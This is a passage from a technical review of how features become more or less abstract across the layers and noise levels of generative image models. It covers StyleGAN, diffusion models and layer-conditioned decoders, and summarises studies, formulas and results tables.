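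The noise had different effects from the styles, even within the same layers. Noise in the coarse layers changed large curls of hair and larger background features, while noise in the fine layers changed small curls and skin pores. Karras and colleagues explain that a style scales a whole feature map by the same amount, so it suits coordinated changes such as turning the head. The noise is independent at each position, so using it to control pose would produce inconsistent faces that the discriminator would reject. A layer can therefore look global or local depending on which of its two inputs we redraw.

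The same distinction explains how the layers nearest the image can control a global feature like the colour scheme. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) calculated how wide an area of the output one position in a layer can affect. In a StyleGAN that produces 256-by-256-pixel images, that area was 251 pixels wide for the third layer, 59 for the seventh and 11 for the eleventh. One position in the eleventh layer affects too small an area to move a head. But a style changes every position in the layer at once, and the same small change made everywhere can turn the whole picture blue.

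### Scoring layers with outside classifiers

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, wanted to find out what "coarse" and "fine" meant in terms people would recognise. Their main model was a StyleGAN trained on a mix of bedroom, living room and dining room images. They grouped room features into four kinds: layout, the objects typical of a type of room, attributes such as indoor lighting, and colour scheme.

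First, they generated 500,000 scenes and scored each one with existing image-recognition tools. One tool estimated the outline of the room, and they defined the layout as the position of the line where two walls meet, relative to the centre of the picture. A second sorted scenes into 365 categories, and a third gave probabilities for 102 attributes. They measured colour with a histogram of hues.

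For each feature, they then took the 2,000 highest-scoring scenes and the 2,000 lowest-scoring. They trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to tell the two groups apart from their latent codes alone. Its boundary is a flat surface in the latent space, and the unit vector $n_i$ perpendicular to that surface is the direction in which feature $i$ should increase.

A boundary alone doesn't prove that the generator can vary the feature. Yang and colleagues found that in a model of bedrooms, even their worst linear classifier, for the attribute "railroad", was 72.3 per cent accurate. The attribute predictor gives every bedroom some score for "railroad", and a linear classifier can often find a pattern in these scores although no bedroom contains a railway. They therefore added a re-scoring step, in which they moved $K = 1{,}000$ new codes along $n_i$ and measured how much the feature's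 score rose:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\Big(F_i\big(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)\big) - F_i\big(G(z^k)\big),\; 0\Big).$$

Here $F_i$ is the outside tool's score for feature $i$, and the step size $\lambda$ was 2. In the bedroom model, re-scoring removed attributes such as "enclosed area", which is true of nearly every bedroom, and ranked "wood" and "indoor lighting" highly. To test a layer of StyleGAN, they applied the shift to that layer's $y^{(\ell)}$ instead of to $z$.

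The formula counts increases but replaces decreases with zero. If a shift changes the lighting score of four rooms by +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.2, the average change is 0.05, but $\Delta s_i$ is 0.1. A shift that only disturbs the image at random would also get a positive score. If the changes in lighting score follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, $\Delta s_i$ is about 0.04. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them to the scores of random directions of the same length.

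The model had 14 layers, numbered from 0 at the start of the generator. The scores showed that layout depended mostly on layers 0–1, objects on layers 2–5, attributes on layers 6–11 and colour on layers 12–13. Yang and colleagues call layers 0–1 the "bottom" because they come first, but these layers are the furthest from the image and correspond to the top layers of a stacked VAE.

They also changed 500 generated scenes at different layers and asked 20 people which layers were most appropriate for changing each feature. The answers were:

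| Feature | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–5 | Layers 6–11 | Layers 12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colour scheme | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The participants' choices agreed with the scores, which is strong evidence that the result doesn't come from a quirk of the recognition tools. But the participants were choosing the best place to make a particular change, so their choices don't show everything that a layer does.

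In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues shifted layers 0–1 in the directions for layout, objects, indoor lighting and colour. All four shifts changed only the layout, so these layers seem to control layout whichever direction is used. For example, a direction that makes the image more like a living room when applied to other layers only moves the viewpoint when applied to these. They showed this in pictures and only for these layers, but this kind of test could show that a layer is specialised.

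The changes made at layers 2–5 are hard to classify as local or global. Yang and colleagues labelled the objects in 500 scenes, pixel by pixel, before and after changing living rooms into bedrooms. Sofas turned into beds and pillows, while ceilings, floors and some lamps stayed where they were. Each replacement affects only part of the picture, but they all result from a single change in room type. A variance map would show several separate patches, but not what connects them.

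In this model the viewpoint comes before the type of room, much as pose was above identity in Zhao and colleagues' ladder-shaped model of faces. The scores don't show whether layout should count as abstract, because that depends on the definition of "abstract".

### What the classifiers add and what they impose

Outside classifiers let us examine thousands of samples and name each change. They also let us measure side effects by moving a code in the direction of one feature and checking the scores of all the others. Yang and colleagues found that changing the layout barely affected any attribute, whereas increasing the indoor lighting also altered the natural lighting. Belghazi and colleagues did not include this check in their traversals.

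The main limitation of this method is that it can find only features that someone chose in advance. If layer 7 controlled the pattern on the curtains, and none of the 102 attributes described curtains, the scores would not show it. The researchers also chose the four levels of the hierarchy themselves, so the experiment could show where each kind of feature was strongest but not whether the network divides up a scene in some other way. Yang and colleagues also note that their layout tool works only indoors, that some of the attribute classifiers are inaccurate, and that a linear boundary can't capture a feature that follows a curved path through the latent space.

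A measuring tool can also give a good score to a bad image. He and colleagues trained a network to give generated faces the pose and expression of a reference photograph by changing StyleGAN's styles, then allowed changes only in certain layers. With only the first three layers active, the pose error was 0.67, the lowest of the five settings they tried, but the model lost control of finer features like expression. With only the seventh to twelfth layers active, the pose error was 0.84, the second lowest, even though these layers can affect areas at most 59 pixels wide and the average face is about 142 pixels wide. The images show that the model matched the pose by tearing the face. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that these layers control pose fairly well.

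One way to avoid errors by classifiers is to build the dataset so that the features of every image are known. Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026), in *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, trained a StyleGAN2 on 10,080 pictures of painted objects, covering every combination of 20 shapes, four kinds of lighting, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three painting styles. An encoder then estimated a code for each of the 16 layers from each picture. For a layer's code $X$, a factor $Y$ such as gloss, and the remaining factors $Z$, they computed

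$$I(X;Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{E}_{perm}\big[I(X;Y_{perm} \mid Z)\big].$$

The first term is the information the code gives about gloss once we know everything else about the picture. With limited data, estimates of this tend to be above zero even when there is no relationship, so the researchers subtracted the average estimate after shuffling the gloss labels. Shape and lighting appeared in layers 0–5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9–15.

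They also trained a linear model to predict gloss from all the layers together and then scrambled one layer's codes at a time. Scrambling layer 6 reduced the accuracy most, so it holds information about gloss that the other layers can't replace. Both measures describe what the codes contain, not how changing a code affects the picture, but moving the codes of the early, middle and late layers gave visibly similar results. Known labels can also mislead. In the source material, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and a preliminary model showed signs of grouping pictures by their brushstrokes, so Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues had to rebuild the data to separate gloss from brushstrokes.

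Removing parts of a generator gives a similar order. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that in a GAN trained on faces, filters in the first layer contribute to high-level facial features, while filters in later layers contribute to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer produce red, green and blue, but this follows from the output format rather than from training.

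Researchers have also scored the layers of diffusion models. *Conditional Balance* (2024) ranks layers by their sensitivity to style and to geometry. As a control, it applies a style through the layers ranked least sensitive to style. This worked worse than using randomly chosen layers, so the ranking also identifies layers that have little effect on style.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, used a procedure much like that of Yang and colleagues. They generated images from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with an outside classifier, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. They then altered two to four of the layers where the prediction was most accurate. This brought the model's output closer to a chosen balance of men and women, reducing the measured gap from 0.564 to 0.087.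 Altering the layers matters because a layer can contain readable information about gender without having much influence on the image.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, came closest to doing without the fixed list of features. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from a diffusion model's activations partway through generation. To find the components responsible for a detail such as the colour of a door, they generated one image with a red door and one with a blue door from the same noise. They used gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the difference in the language model's answer.

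To check the estimates, Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other image. Across five attributes, replacing four components changed the attribute 56 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for random components. Replacing 32 changed it 86 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random ones. Some components near the input scored highly for every attribute, while the importance of the others depended on the attribute. Another language model judged whether each replacement had succeeded, and they did not check its judgements against people's.

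This method can test any feature that someone can put into words, without training a new classifier. But the researcher still has to think of a feature, such as a door's colour, before testing which components control it.

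## Noise level and network depth in diffusion models

A diffusion model has two kinds of depth. One is the noise level, with the noisiest image at the top, and the other is the position of a layer inside the network that removes the noise. The whole network runs again at every noise level, so a model with 1,000 noise levels and 28 blocks has 28,000 combinations of noise level and block to examine. Features could become more abstract along one kind of depth and not the other, and researchers have tested the two with different methods.

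### Adding noise and restoring the image

The noise-and-restore test compares noise levels. We take a photograph $x_0$, add noise up to level $t$, and let the diffusion model turn the result back into a clean image. We can add all the noise at once, because the small steps combine into

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases.

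This is the version of the redrawing test that keeps an upper layer and redraws all the layers below it. The restored image depends on the photograph only through $x_t$, so any resemblance beyond chance must come from what $x_t$ preserved. If noisier levels hold more abstract features, raising $t$ should change the details first and the kind of object last.

Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, who introduced the test in 2020, concluded from pictures of faces that a little noise changes only fine details, and that only large-scale features survive a lot of noise. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) agreed with the conclusion about a little noise but not the one about a lot.

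One experiment used a model of 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photographs, with no class labels and 1,000 noise levels. At low noise levels, only local details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Near the middle of the noise range, the class changed abruptly, but some low-level features remained as parts of the new object. The leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A car turned into a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

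To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs and their restored versions through ConvNeXt, an image classifier. At each hidden layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations for each photograph and those for its restored version. They centred and scaled the activations first, so unrelated photographs should have a similarity near zero.

Similarity in the early layers began to fall first and fell smoothly. Similarity in the classifier's final scores stayed high until about $t = 500$ and then dropped sharply. After the drop, the order of the layers reversed, and the early layers were the most similar. Several ResNets, an older family of classifiers, showed the same pattern.

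Up to the middle of the process, adding noise removes detail but leaves the category, as the hypothesis predicts. Beyond the middle, $x_t$ no longer determines the category but still carries some low-level features, so the noisiest levels are not the most abstract.

The drop may look sharper than it is because the researchers plotted the most common similarity at each noise level, not the average. Suppose that restored images either keep their class, with a similarity near 0.9, or lose it, with a similarity near 0.1. When the share that lose it passes about half, the most common value jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, even if that share is growing slowly. This wouldn't explain why the order of the layers reverses, though.

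The measure also depends on the classifier, since "low-level" here means whatever the classifier's early layers respond to. That includes colour, which can extend over the whole picture, so the features that survive heavy noise may be simple without being local.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Sclocchi and colleagues explained the sudden change of class with the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data with a known hierarchy. It starts by picking a class, one of $v$ symbols. A rule replaces the class with a string of $s$ symbols, further rules replace each of those symbols with $s$ new ones, and so on for $L$ levels. The result is a string of $s^L$ symbols, which correspond to pixels.

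Each symbol has $m$ alternative strings, chosen at random when the rules are set up, so a class can take a huge number of forms. No two symbols at the same level share a string, so clean data always reveal their class. The rules use $vm$ of the $v^s$ possible strings, which is a fraction

$$f = \frac{vm}{v^s} = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}} .$$

If $f$ is small, an error usually produces a string that matches no rule, and the neighbouring symbols help to correct it.

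For such data, one can work out the best possible restoration exactly. An algorithm called belief propagation passes estimates up the tree, from the noisy symbols at the bottom to the class, and then back down. Let $p$ be the belief in the correct symbol at one level, so that $q = p^s$ is the belief that all $s$ symbols in a string are correct. Averaged over the random choice of rules, the belief one level up is approximately

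$$p' = \frac{q + f\,r\,(1-q)}{q + f\,(1-q)}, \qquad r = \frac{m-1}{mv-1} .$$

If at least one symbol is wrong, the string is still legal with probability of about $f$. Of the $mv-1$ other legal strings, a fraction $r = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ have the same parent as the correct string and would give the right answer by chance.

One of the published examples has $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$ and ten levels, so $f$ is 1/4. We can apply the formula repeatedly from two slightly different starting points:

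| Levels above the bottom | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 (class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the starting belief is above about 0.29, each level corrects more errors than it passes on, and the class becomes nearly certain. Below that threshold, errors accumulate until the belief in the correct class is 1/32, which is chance. Near this threshold, a small change in the noise at the bottom of the tree therefore has a large effect on the class, and the effect is more abrupt in deeper trees.

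In the right-hand column the class is lost, but the noisy data still give each bottom symbol a belief of 0.25, eight times chance. A restored sample of this artificial data therefore tends to belong to a new class but keep many of the original symbols, like the wolf with the leopard's eyes.

The transition requires $sf$ to be less than 1. When the beliefs are nearly certain, each level multiplies the remaining error by about $sf$, because a string has $s$ chances to contain an error and a fraction $f$ of errors go unnoticed. In the example, $sf$ is 1/2. If $sf$ is above 1, even slight noise will destroy the class in a deep enough tree.

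Sclocchi and colleagues also trained a seven-layer classifier on artificial data from a seven-level tree and repeated the comparison of activations. The order of the layers reversed, as it did in ConvNeXt, so the similarity measure can detect the reversal in data that really have such a hierarchy.

A sudden change of class isn't by itself evidence of a hierarchy, because restored samples also begin to switch clusters at some noise level when the data form just two clusters. The more distinctive prediction is that low-level features persist after the class changes, and Sclocchi and colleagues showed that simple cluster models don't produce this. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that experiments on language also confirmed the predicted transition.

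The tree is still a simplified model of a photograph. Every low-level symbol in it is local, so nothing in the tree corresponds to the direction of the light. It also assumes that the restoration uses the correct rules, whereas a real network has to learn them.

### Typical images at each noise level

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, looked for the most typical images at each noise level. They started with a noisy image and repeatedly adjusted it to make it more probable at that level, until it reached a local peak in probability, or mode. This resembles activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues used on single hidden units, but it raises the probability of the whole image instead of one unit's activation.

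No extra training is necessary, because the network's estimate of the noise also gives the direction of increasing probability. The images at the peaks come out clean, which is surprising at first, since nearly every image at that level is noisy. The reason is a formula for $\hat x_0$, the average clean image behind a noisy one:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, g_t}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}} .$$

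Here $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log probability at $x_t$, which points towards more probable images. At a peak of the probability the gradient is zero, so the average clean image is $x_t$ scaled up by a constant factor.

On Fashion-MNIST, the modes at low noise looked like individual items of clothing. At higher noise they merged into fewer, plainer prototypes that resembled whole classes. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of concepts inside the diffusion model.

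But much of the merging would happen with any data. Suppose a dataset contains only two pictures, a distance of $2a$ apart in pixel space. If the noise has a standard deviation below $a$, the distribution of noisy pictures has two peaks. With more noise, it has a single peak halfway between them. So pictures merge if they are close pixel by pixel, whatever they show. Items of clothing in Fashion-MNIST are centred on a plain background, so two shirts overlap almost completely. Two photographs of the same dog in different poses may be further apart than photographs of a dog and a cat in the same pose.

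With enough noise, all the modes merge into one that represents the entire dataset rather than any one class. The class-like prototypes must therefore lie at intermediate noise levels, which fits the finding that the class is lost near the middle. Wang and colleagues searched only up to level 400 or 500 out of 1,000 in their main experiments, on coloured digits and faces.

### When the class, the outline and the edges appear

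Other recent work measures how much information each noise level contributes. In *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, Premkumar (2026) trained an encoder to summarise each image in two short codes, one to guide the diffusion model at noise levels below a chosen boundary and the other to guide it above. Neither the encoder nor the diffusion model received labels.

When the boundary was a tenth of the way through the process, the low-noise codes for handwritten digits showed no grouping by digit, while the high-noise codes formed clear clusters. As Premkumar moved the boundary up, the low-noise code contained more information about the digit. The lowest noise levels therefore handle details that have little to do with the category, which agrees with the first half of the noise-and-restore results.

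These details also take up most of the model's information. Premkumar estimates that the information connecting images with their labels is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the total. The exact ratio means little, because the total grows with the precision used to specify each pixel's brightness. The estimate also leaves out any abstract features of an image that its label doesn't capture.

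Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, developed a way to find out when any chosen feature appears. They compare two networks that remove noise, one of which also receives the feature $Y$, for example the class. Let $\gamma$ be the ratio of signal to noise, $X_\gamma$ the noisy image, and $m_\varnothing$ and $m_Y$ the smallest possible squared errors without and with the feature. Then

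$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,I(Y;X_\gamma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[m_\varnothing(\gamma) - m_Y(\gamma)\big].$$

The left side is the rate at which the noisy image gains information about the feature as the noise decreases. The right side is half the improvement from being given the feature in advance, which is measurable.

They applied this to three features of ImageNet photographs: the class, a mask showing which pixels belong to the object, and the lines found by an edge detector. Since the features overlap, they measured what the mask adds to the class, and then what the edges add to both. They did this for diffusion models working on four representations of the same images:

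| What the model adds noise to | Order in which information appears, from high noise to low |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Mask before class |
| Codes from an ordinary VAE | Not a clean sequence of class, mask, edges |
| Codes from a VAE aligned with a recognition network | Class first, then mask and edges overlapping |
| Features of DINOv2, a recognition network | Class, then mask, then edges |

Only the last model has the order one would expect if noisier levels were more abstract. In pixel space, the object's outline appeared before its class and contributed more information. The method counts any information the two share as coming from the class, which biases the comparison towards the class, so this is fairly strong evidence that the outline comes first. In StyleGAN, layout also came before the type of room.

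The likely reason is that noise first erases the features that least affect the numbers it is added to, whether or not those features are abstract. The outline of a white dog on dark grass greatly changes thousands of pixels, while the difference between two breeds may change only a few. DINOv2's features already respond strongly to the kind of object, so when noise is added to them, the class can survive more noise than the outline. The clean order in the last model may therefore come mostly from DINOv2 and not from what the diffusion model learned.

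The estimates depend on trained networks, which only approximate the smallest possible errors. For the DINOv2 model, Pan and colleagues checked the result by measuring the mask before the class and by using a network less than a sixth of the size. The class still appeared first in both checks. The same method confirmed that diffusion on small photographs settles broad patches of light and dark before fine texture.

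### The layers inside the network

Within the diffusion network itself, the layers furthest from the data are in the middle. The network takes in a noisy image, or a compressed code for one, and produces an output of the same size, so its last layers are as close to the data as its first. This is true of both the U-Net, the older design, which shrinks its input to a small grid called the bottleneck and then enlarges it again, and the diffusion transformer, which cuts its input into patches and passes them through a long series of blocks of equal size.

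In a classifier, by contrast, the last layer is next to the label. If layers farther from the data are more abstract, abstraction should rise from layer to layer in a classifier, but rise and then fall in a diffusion network.

In *LayerSync*, Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. They trained linear classifiers on each block's activations to recognise objects or to label regions of a picture. Accuracy rose with depth to a peak and then declined in the final blocks, which turn the features back into an image code. The blocks also fell into three groups according to how strongly their activations correlated. They describe these as an early group for local features, a middle group for global features, and a final group for decoding. The correlations alone don't show what each group does, but the classifier results support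 the distinction between the middle and final groups.

They mainly aimed to improve training by making an early block's activations more like those of a later one. They excluded the last 20 per cent of the network as a source of later blocks because they considered it too specialised in low-level decoding. In one experiment, a model trained with block 8 aligned to block 16 produced images after 160 passes through the data that were about as good as an ordinary model's after 1,400. Yet the average accuracy of the object classifiers was 32.4 per cent higher, and the best layer often moved towards the target block. So the architecture doesn't fix where the most recognisable features appear, and two models can produce equally good images even if their layers differ considerably.

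Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, found a less regular pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class numbers. A low score means that the images mostly belong to the same class, or to classes with similar numbers:

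| Part of the U-Net | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First enlarging block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second enlarging block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third enlarging block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

For everyday objects, the bottleneck is the most class-specific, and the scores worsen steadily from there to the output. For pet breeds, the second enlarging block scores best. Kim and colleagues suggest that a coarse shape is enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant, while telling breeds apart takes finer detail. In the pet photographs, features in the bottleneck grouped animals by their position in the picture, those in the second enlarging block grouped them by breed, and those in the third responded to textures such as grass.

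The pet scores are weak evidence by themselves. Ten images drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, so even in the best layer many features must have little to do with breed. The order of the class numbers is also arbitrary. A separately trained classifier gives a clearer result, recognising 88.6 per cent of breeds from the second enlarging block but only 70.0 per cent from the bottleneck. However, the later block has a finer grid, which may account for some of the difference.

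Whether a layer looks abstract therefore depends on the categories tested. If "abstract" means staying the same while details change, a feature for animals in a certain position and a feature for spaniels both qualify, but they are in different layers. The studies' results are consistent for the final layers, where both the U-Net and SiT-XL/2 return to low-level features. Kim and colleagues also tested five blocks, from 6 to 22, of the diffusion transformer DiT and found the most breed-specific features in block 14.

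Their results also show that the same layer can look more or less abstract depending on the noise level, so a finding about layers can't be treated as a finding about noise levels. In the bottleneck, the score for Caltech-101 improved from 11.91 with no added noise to 8.17 at level 200 out of 1,000. For pet breeds, the second enlarging block did best at level 25.

### Features that cause other features

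In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced how features in one layer of FLUX.1 affect features in later layers. FLUX.1 generates images from written prompts and processes words and image patches in two connected streams. They replaced part of each block with a sparse approximation whose features they could interpret, then calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. They could also multiply a feature's activation by a chosen number during generation and look at the resulting image, which is a modern version of clamping a hidden unit.

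For 20 features in the image stream, the text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9 per cent in the first of the four generation steps to 5.4 per cent in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The kind of object is therefore settled while the image is still very noisy. This is compatible with the result that outlines come before classes in pixel space, because here the prompt names the object from the start and the model works on compressed codes.

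The contributions across layers were less orderly. In the last step, most of the image stream's contributions to features in block 12 came from blocks 0, 1 and 4 to 7, and almost none came from blocks 2 and 3. The analysis covers only the first 16 of the network's 57 blocks, so it can't show whether the final blocks return to low-level detail.

In one example, an object is represented earlier in the network than its colour, which reverses the usual order from simple to abstract. A feature in block 10 of the image stream responds to red regions on any object. When prompted for a white stop sign, the model usually made it red, and Mazur and colleagues traced this to text features in blocks 0 to 7 that associate stop signs with red. The object comes first because the network starts from words and has to derive the object's appearance from them.

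They tested this explanation on eight prompts that asked for objects in unusual colours. The model produced the requested colour 36.2 per cent of the time. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56.2 per cent, and also suppressing three of the associated text features raised it to 82.1 per cent. But the larger intervention destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of the images, including all 30 attempts at a blue strawberry. The features that carry a strawberry's colour also seem to carry much of what makes it recognisable.

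## Decoders trained to draw images from one layer

Researchers can sample images from a hidden layer of an image classifier, which can't generate images itself, by training a second network. This network, a layer-conditioned decoder, is a generative model that learns which images could have produced a given set of activations. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the decoder learns an approximation $p_\theta(x \mid h_\ell)$ to the true distribution $p(x \mid h_\ell)$, where $x$ is an image and $h_\ell$ is the activations of layer $\ell$.

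To test a layer, we run a photograph through the classifier up to that layer, give the activations to the decoder, and draw many images. The layer probably kept the features that all the images share and discarded those that vary. For example, if a photograph of a red car on grass produces cars of many colours, all on grass, the layer seems to have kept the object and the background but lost the colour. The reasoning is the same as when we keep an upper layer of a stacked VAE and redraw everything below it, except that here a separately trained network does the redrawing.

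Earlier researchers had trained decoders to produce the single image that minimises squared error. That image is the average of all the images that fit the activations, so if the layer had lost a car's colour, the car would come out in a muddy mixture of colours. A blurred reconstruction shows that the layer has lost some information, but it takes several samples to see which details are missing.

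### Samples from small classifiers

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) trained classifiers on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 256 units, and an output layer with one score per class. They trained a separate PixelCNN++ decoder for each layer of each classifier. The decoder draws an image one pixel at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, and each pixel depends on the pixels already drawn and on the layer's activations.

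Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original image. Samples from the second layer kept the position, style and colour of objects, but finer details varied. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, especially on CIFAR-10, but kept the colours, the structure of objects and the texture of the scene. This is roughly the order one would expect if higher layers are more abstract.

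The MNIST samples fit the idea that higher layers are more abstract less well, because they looked similar at every layer up to the output. Even the ten output scores preserved the style and slant of the digit. The classifier was 99.6 per cent accurate, so it evidently could recognise digits without becoming invariant to handwriting. The exact scores can carry this much information because they depend on how much a digit resembles each of the other classes. For example, a 7 that looks slightly like a 1 gets different scores from a 7 that looks slightly like a 9.

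Samples can also vary because the decoder is inaccurate. To check for this, Nash and colleagues ran the samples back through the classifier and measured how far their activations were from those of the original image. For comparison, they did the same with the original's nearest neighbour in the training set. At both convolutional layers, a random sample was closer than the nearest training image. At the fully connected layer, the average distances were:

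| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 0.122 | 0.292 | 0.528 |
| One random sample | 0.135 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Closest of ten samples | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.579 |

The CIFAR-10 samples fell well short of the standard set by the nearest of tens of thousands of training images. That standard is demanding, but the gap is large enough that some of the samples' variety probably comes from the decoder and not from any invariance in the layer.

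The training method also affects how varied the samples are. Nash and colleagues compared their samples with published ones from a stacked GAN, which varied much less. The GAN's training objective included a term to stop it from returning the same image every time, and the weight its designers chose for this term partly determined how varied the samples were. A PixelCNN++ learns by maximising the probability of real images, which penalises both too much variety and too little, so the spread of its samples is easier to interpret.

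### A bound on the information in a layer

The same decoder gives an estimate of how much information a layer holds about the image. The mutual information between the image and the layer is

$$I(x;h) = H(x) - H(x \mid h),$$

where $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about the image beforehand and $H(x \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. We can't compute $H(x \mid h)$ without the true distribution $p(x \mid h)$, but we can measure the decoder's cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_\theta(x \mid h)$ over real images that it hasn't trained on. This splits into two parts:

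$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid h)\big] = H(x \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid h)\,\|\,p_\theta(x \mid h)\big)\big].$$

The divergence can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least $H(x \mid h)$. Substituting it into the first formula gives

$$I(x;h) \;\ge\; H(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid h)\big].$$

The gap between the mutual information and the bound is the average divergence between the true distribution and the decoder's, so a weak decoder makes a layer seem to hold less information than it does. Suppose a dataset has eight equally likely pictures, so $H(x)$ is 3 bits, and a layer identifies the picture exactly. The mutual information is then also 3 bits. If a decoder gives the correct picture a probability of one half, its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound is 2 bits. A decoder that ignored the activations would give a bound of 0 at best,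 whatever the layer contained.

A layer may hold much more information about the image than any bound researchers can obtain will show. A classifier adds no noise when it computes its activations, so a layer loses information only where different images produce exactly the same activations. With hundreds of real-valued units, this may be rare. A high layer could therefore hold nearly all the information in the image, much of it in differences between activations that are too small for a decoder to use. For this reason, Darlow and Storkey (2019), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, describe the bound as an estimate of usable information. If the bound falls from one layer to the next, the higher layer may hold less information, or hold the same information in a form that is harder to decode.

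The bound generally fell with depth in the classifiers that Nash and colleagues tested. It fell by far the most between the first and second convolutional layers, although the samples changed most at later layers. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

Another of their experiments shows how little the total reveals about which features a layer has lost. They trained three classifiers on MNIST digits that had been randomly moved, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas, and then trained decoders on the fully connected layer just before the output. A lower cross-entropy means that the layer holds more usable information (a nat is about 1.44 bits):

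| Classifier | Accuracy | Decoder's cross-entropy | Position of the digit in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.7% | 699.55 nats | Preserved |
| Convolutional with global pooling | 98.9% | 704.01 nats | Varies |
| Fully connected throughout | 95.0% | 715.17 nats | Preserved |

Global pooling keeps only the strongest response of each feature anywhere in the image, so it discards the digit's position. The loss is about 4.5 nats, enough to pick one of 90 equally likely positions. The samples still preserved the digit's style and orientation, which the blurred single-image reconstructions could not have shown. The fully connected classifier lost the most information of the three but kept the position.

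### Before and after training

Darlow and Storkey applied the method to a 21-layer ResNet classifier. They used CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small photographs, split equally between training the classifier, training the decoders and computing the bound. They examined four points in the network, numbered 1 to 4 from the image upward. Point 4 is an averaged version of point 3, with one sixteenth as many values.

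During training, the bound rose for the first few passes through the data and then declined. By the end, it had fallen by 267 nats at the second point, 120 at the third and 67 at the fourth. The second point lost the most, but its samples differed only in overall hue and colour. A loss of 267 nats is only about an eighth of a bit for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image. Darlow and Storkey conclude that mutual information alone doesn't show what kind of information a network has discarded.

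They also trained decoders on the ResNet while its weights were still random. At the third point, the bound was higher than after the ResNet was trained, yet the samples looked like poor versions of their classes. At the fourth, the samples shared features such as background colour with the original photograph, but often lost the shape of the object. After training, the samples were recognisable as horses or trucks, while the colours of vehicles and backgrounds varied. The network still kept some irrelevant detail, since the trees behind one truck appeared in the samples.

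The untrained network is a valuable control because it shows which features are preserved without learning. Training made the category more stable and the colours less stable, which is good evidence that classifiers learn to make their upper layers more abstract. Each decoder took about 15 days to train on one graphics processor and was still improving when Darlow and Storkey stopped, so the bounds understate what the layers contain.

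### Diffusion decoders for larger photographs

PixelCNN++ doesn't scale well to large images. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) replaces it with a diffusion model that generates photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. At each denoising step, the model also receives the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet produces for the original photograph. It is trained without labels.

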